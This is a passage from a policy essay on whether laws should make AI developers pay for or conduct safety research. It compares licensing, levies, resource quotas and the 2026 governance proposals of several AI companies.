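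Inspectors could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile, so carmakers knew when they had succeeded. AI developers have no comparable measure of safety. If a licence depended on a benchmark that mostly tracked general ability, a company could earn the licence by building a bigger model. If it depended on convincing an official, the company might put its effort into presentation. A licensing law would therefore need better tests first, which governments could fund or require companies to develop.

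The American government already appears to block some models. ARI (2026), a policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". This gives researchers little guidance, because a company can hardly invent a method to meet a standard it doesn't know. The Civitas Institute argues that the president has no legal basis for a system of vetting models before release.

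In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want to avoid both pure self-regulation and strict approval before release. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders propose a stricter measure, a ban on superintelligence. The ban would give developers less reason to study how to control superintelligent systems, since they could not lawfully build one, but they would still need safety research for the models that remained legal.

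### Making companies pay for research

Lawmakers could also require each frontier developer to devote a fixed share of its computing power, staff or budget to safety research. This would create a duty to try to produce new methods more clearly than any other instrument would. But companies could relabel product work as safety research, so an auditor would need a legal definition of the term and access to the company's records.

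A levy avoids that problem because the company only has to pay. Britain used to ask gambling companies for voluntary contributions towards research and treatment for gambling addiction, and some gave token amounts. The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025 now require them to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from gamblers after paying out winnings, depending on the type of business. A fifth of the money goes to research. If three AI companies each earned $50 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $1.5 billion for safety research, and a public body could choose the projects that companies had least reason to fund. Outside researchers would still need access to unreleased models, so the law would have to require companies to provide it.

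The threat of a levy is sometimes enough to make an industry pay for joint research. In the early 1970s, American senators were considering a tax on electricity to pay for a federal research agency. In 1972 the utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute and began to fund joint research themselves. AI developers have no joint research institute on that scale, perhaps because no government has seriously threatened to tax them for one.

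Governments could instead fund safety research from general taxation. This would produce methods, but a farmer who never uses a chatbot would then help pay to reduce a risk that companies impose on her. Public money is easier to defend for research that benefits everyone and that no company's product makes necessary, such as research into better defences against disease.

### What the companies asked for

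On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to assess a model's risks both before using it internally and before releasing it. The limits on self-improvement include the 60-to-90-day wait mentioned earlier.

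Amodei's principle on pace would do the most to advance safety research. Under this principle, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company that wanted to go further would then have to find better safeguards. Amodei has not proposed a minimum amount of safety research, and his outline leaves open how officials would measure the improvement in safeguards.

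In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared standards. They want limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so this might require new methods too.

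But the essay does not propose a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from better reasoning.

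OpenAI has publicly supported some regulation. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI (Wheeler, 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*). In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and in September Altman welcomed a federal framework with uniform safety requirements. In October, however, he called for a "lighter touch" and said that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. It is therefore hard to know which binding rule the company would support.

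The other large developers' positions vary widely. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five companies a few weeks before the November essays. The table combines those findings with the later proposals, and the last column is a judgement about the likely effect on research.

| Company | Who could stop a dangerous model | Outside audits | Pressure to find new safety methods |
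|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government | Yes, with evaluators inside companies | Strong, if officials can measure safeguards |
| OpenAI | Not specified; developers would agree on thresholds | Yes | Moderate, mostly for monitoring |
| Google | Nobody directly; developers would certify their own models to a supervised industry body | Yes, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Weak |
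| Microsoft (proposal from 2023) | A licensing agency | As part of licensing | Depends on the conditions of the licence |
| Meta | Nobody; it rejects review before release but would show the government partly trained models | Not mentioned | None |

None of these proposals requires developers to devote a share of their resources to safety or to pay a levy for safety research. Such requirements would create the most direct duty to advance safety methods.

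### Lobbying, and who writes the rules

Developers have lobbied both for and against binding rules. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* describes how the industry opposed the bill and legislators changed it dramatically. The opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments and then cautiously favoured the amended bill, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic later supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that in June 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

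Both sides also spend money on elections. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The fund opposes strict state regulation and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z asks for rules that protect people while letting small companies compete. The firm invests in many such companies, so it is also asking on behalf of its own portfolio.

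This history gives critics good reason to suspect that large companies will shape any law to suit themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and doubts that he should decide who sets the pace. An expensive licence could keep newcomers out, and a slower race could preserve the leader's position.

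The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) saw a warning sign in OpenAI's June proposal, which described in some detail how federal law should override state law but said much less about how to measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors. A legislator who adopted that plan might remove the states' rules long before the federal ones worked.

However, a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. One test is how much the rule would burden the company that proposed it. A levy on revenue falls most heavily on the largest companies and spares start-ups, so it would be a poor way for incumbents to protect themselves. Licences and exemptions from liability are easier to abuse. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers, giving outsiders a formal role in writing the standards, and letting courts review decisions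 to refuse a licence.

### Other objections

Regulators' limited knowledge is a stronger objection to some obligations than to others. Amodei acknowledges that officials often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Trump gave complexity as a reason to let companies police themselves, and City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules. But while an official needs considerable expertise to decide whether a model is safe, collecting a levy or checking how many chips a safety team received takes much less. For technical judgements, the state can require developers to make the case that their models are safe and license independent testers to examine that case. It can also pay enough to hire some of the industry's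 experts, many of whom are worried about safety.

One objection to outside obligations is that foreign rivals will carry on regardless. Meta warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Koonin argues that it is much harder to regulate the development of AI than its use, because the knowledge is public, companies can buy the computing power, and no country can control what others build. This is a serious objection to a long national pause. It is weaker against an obligation to do research, since a method that makes American models safer protects people from those models whatever China does, and a Chinese company might adopt the method if its inventors publish it. A government can also apply a levy to all AI sold in its country, so that foreign developers pay it too. The research would still take some chips and staff away from the race, but probably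 not enough to change who wins. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies can be more careful without falling behind.

**Compliance will displace research.** If a company has 200 safety researchers and new reporting rules take up a quarter of their time, it loses the work of 50 people unless it hires others to write the reports. Companies may also treat the reports as a box-ticking exercise. thezvi values companies' published risk reports but can't see how to specify one that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Legislators could limit the loss of research by accepting a single report for several jurisdictions and by not counting compliance work towards any share of resources that companies must devote to safety. A company that does hardly any safety research has little to lose in this way.

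### What remains of the moral duty

A law can settle some questions that morality leaves open. If Congress required every frontier developer to use 15% of its computing power for safety research, a company that did so could reasonably say it had contributed its fair share to the industry's shared knowledge. It would no longer have to guess what share was fair, or worry that its rivals were contributing less.

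A developer would still have duties that the law did not cover. When Ford designed the Pinto, no federal standard limited fuel leaks in rear-end collisions, but Ford was wrong to ignore its own crash tests. A developer whose researchers find a danger that the legal tests miss should investigate it, even if it has met every legal requirement. A developer that pays a levy has perhaps met the part of its duty that comes from profit, but it still has to find out how dangerous its own models are.

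Legal penalties can also weaken the moral motive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late arrivals there roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres withdrew it, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could buy. AI companies may not respond as parents did, and a much larger fine might deter either group. But a penalty of $1 million would be small for a company with billions in revenue, and its managers might treat it as the price of skipping safety research. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the penalty higher than what the company saves and by requiring it to do the research as well as pay.
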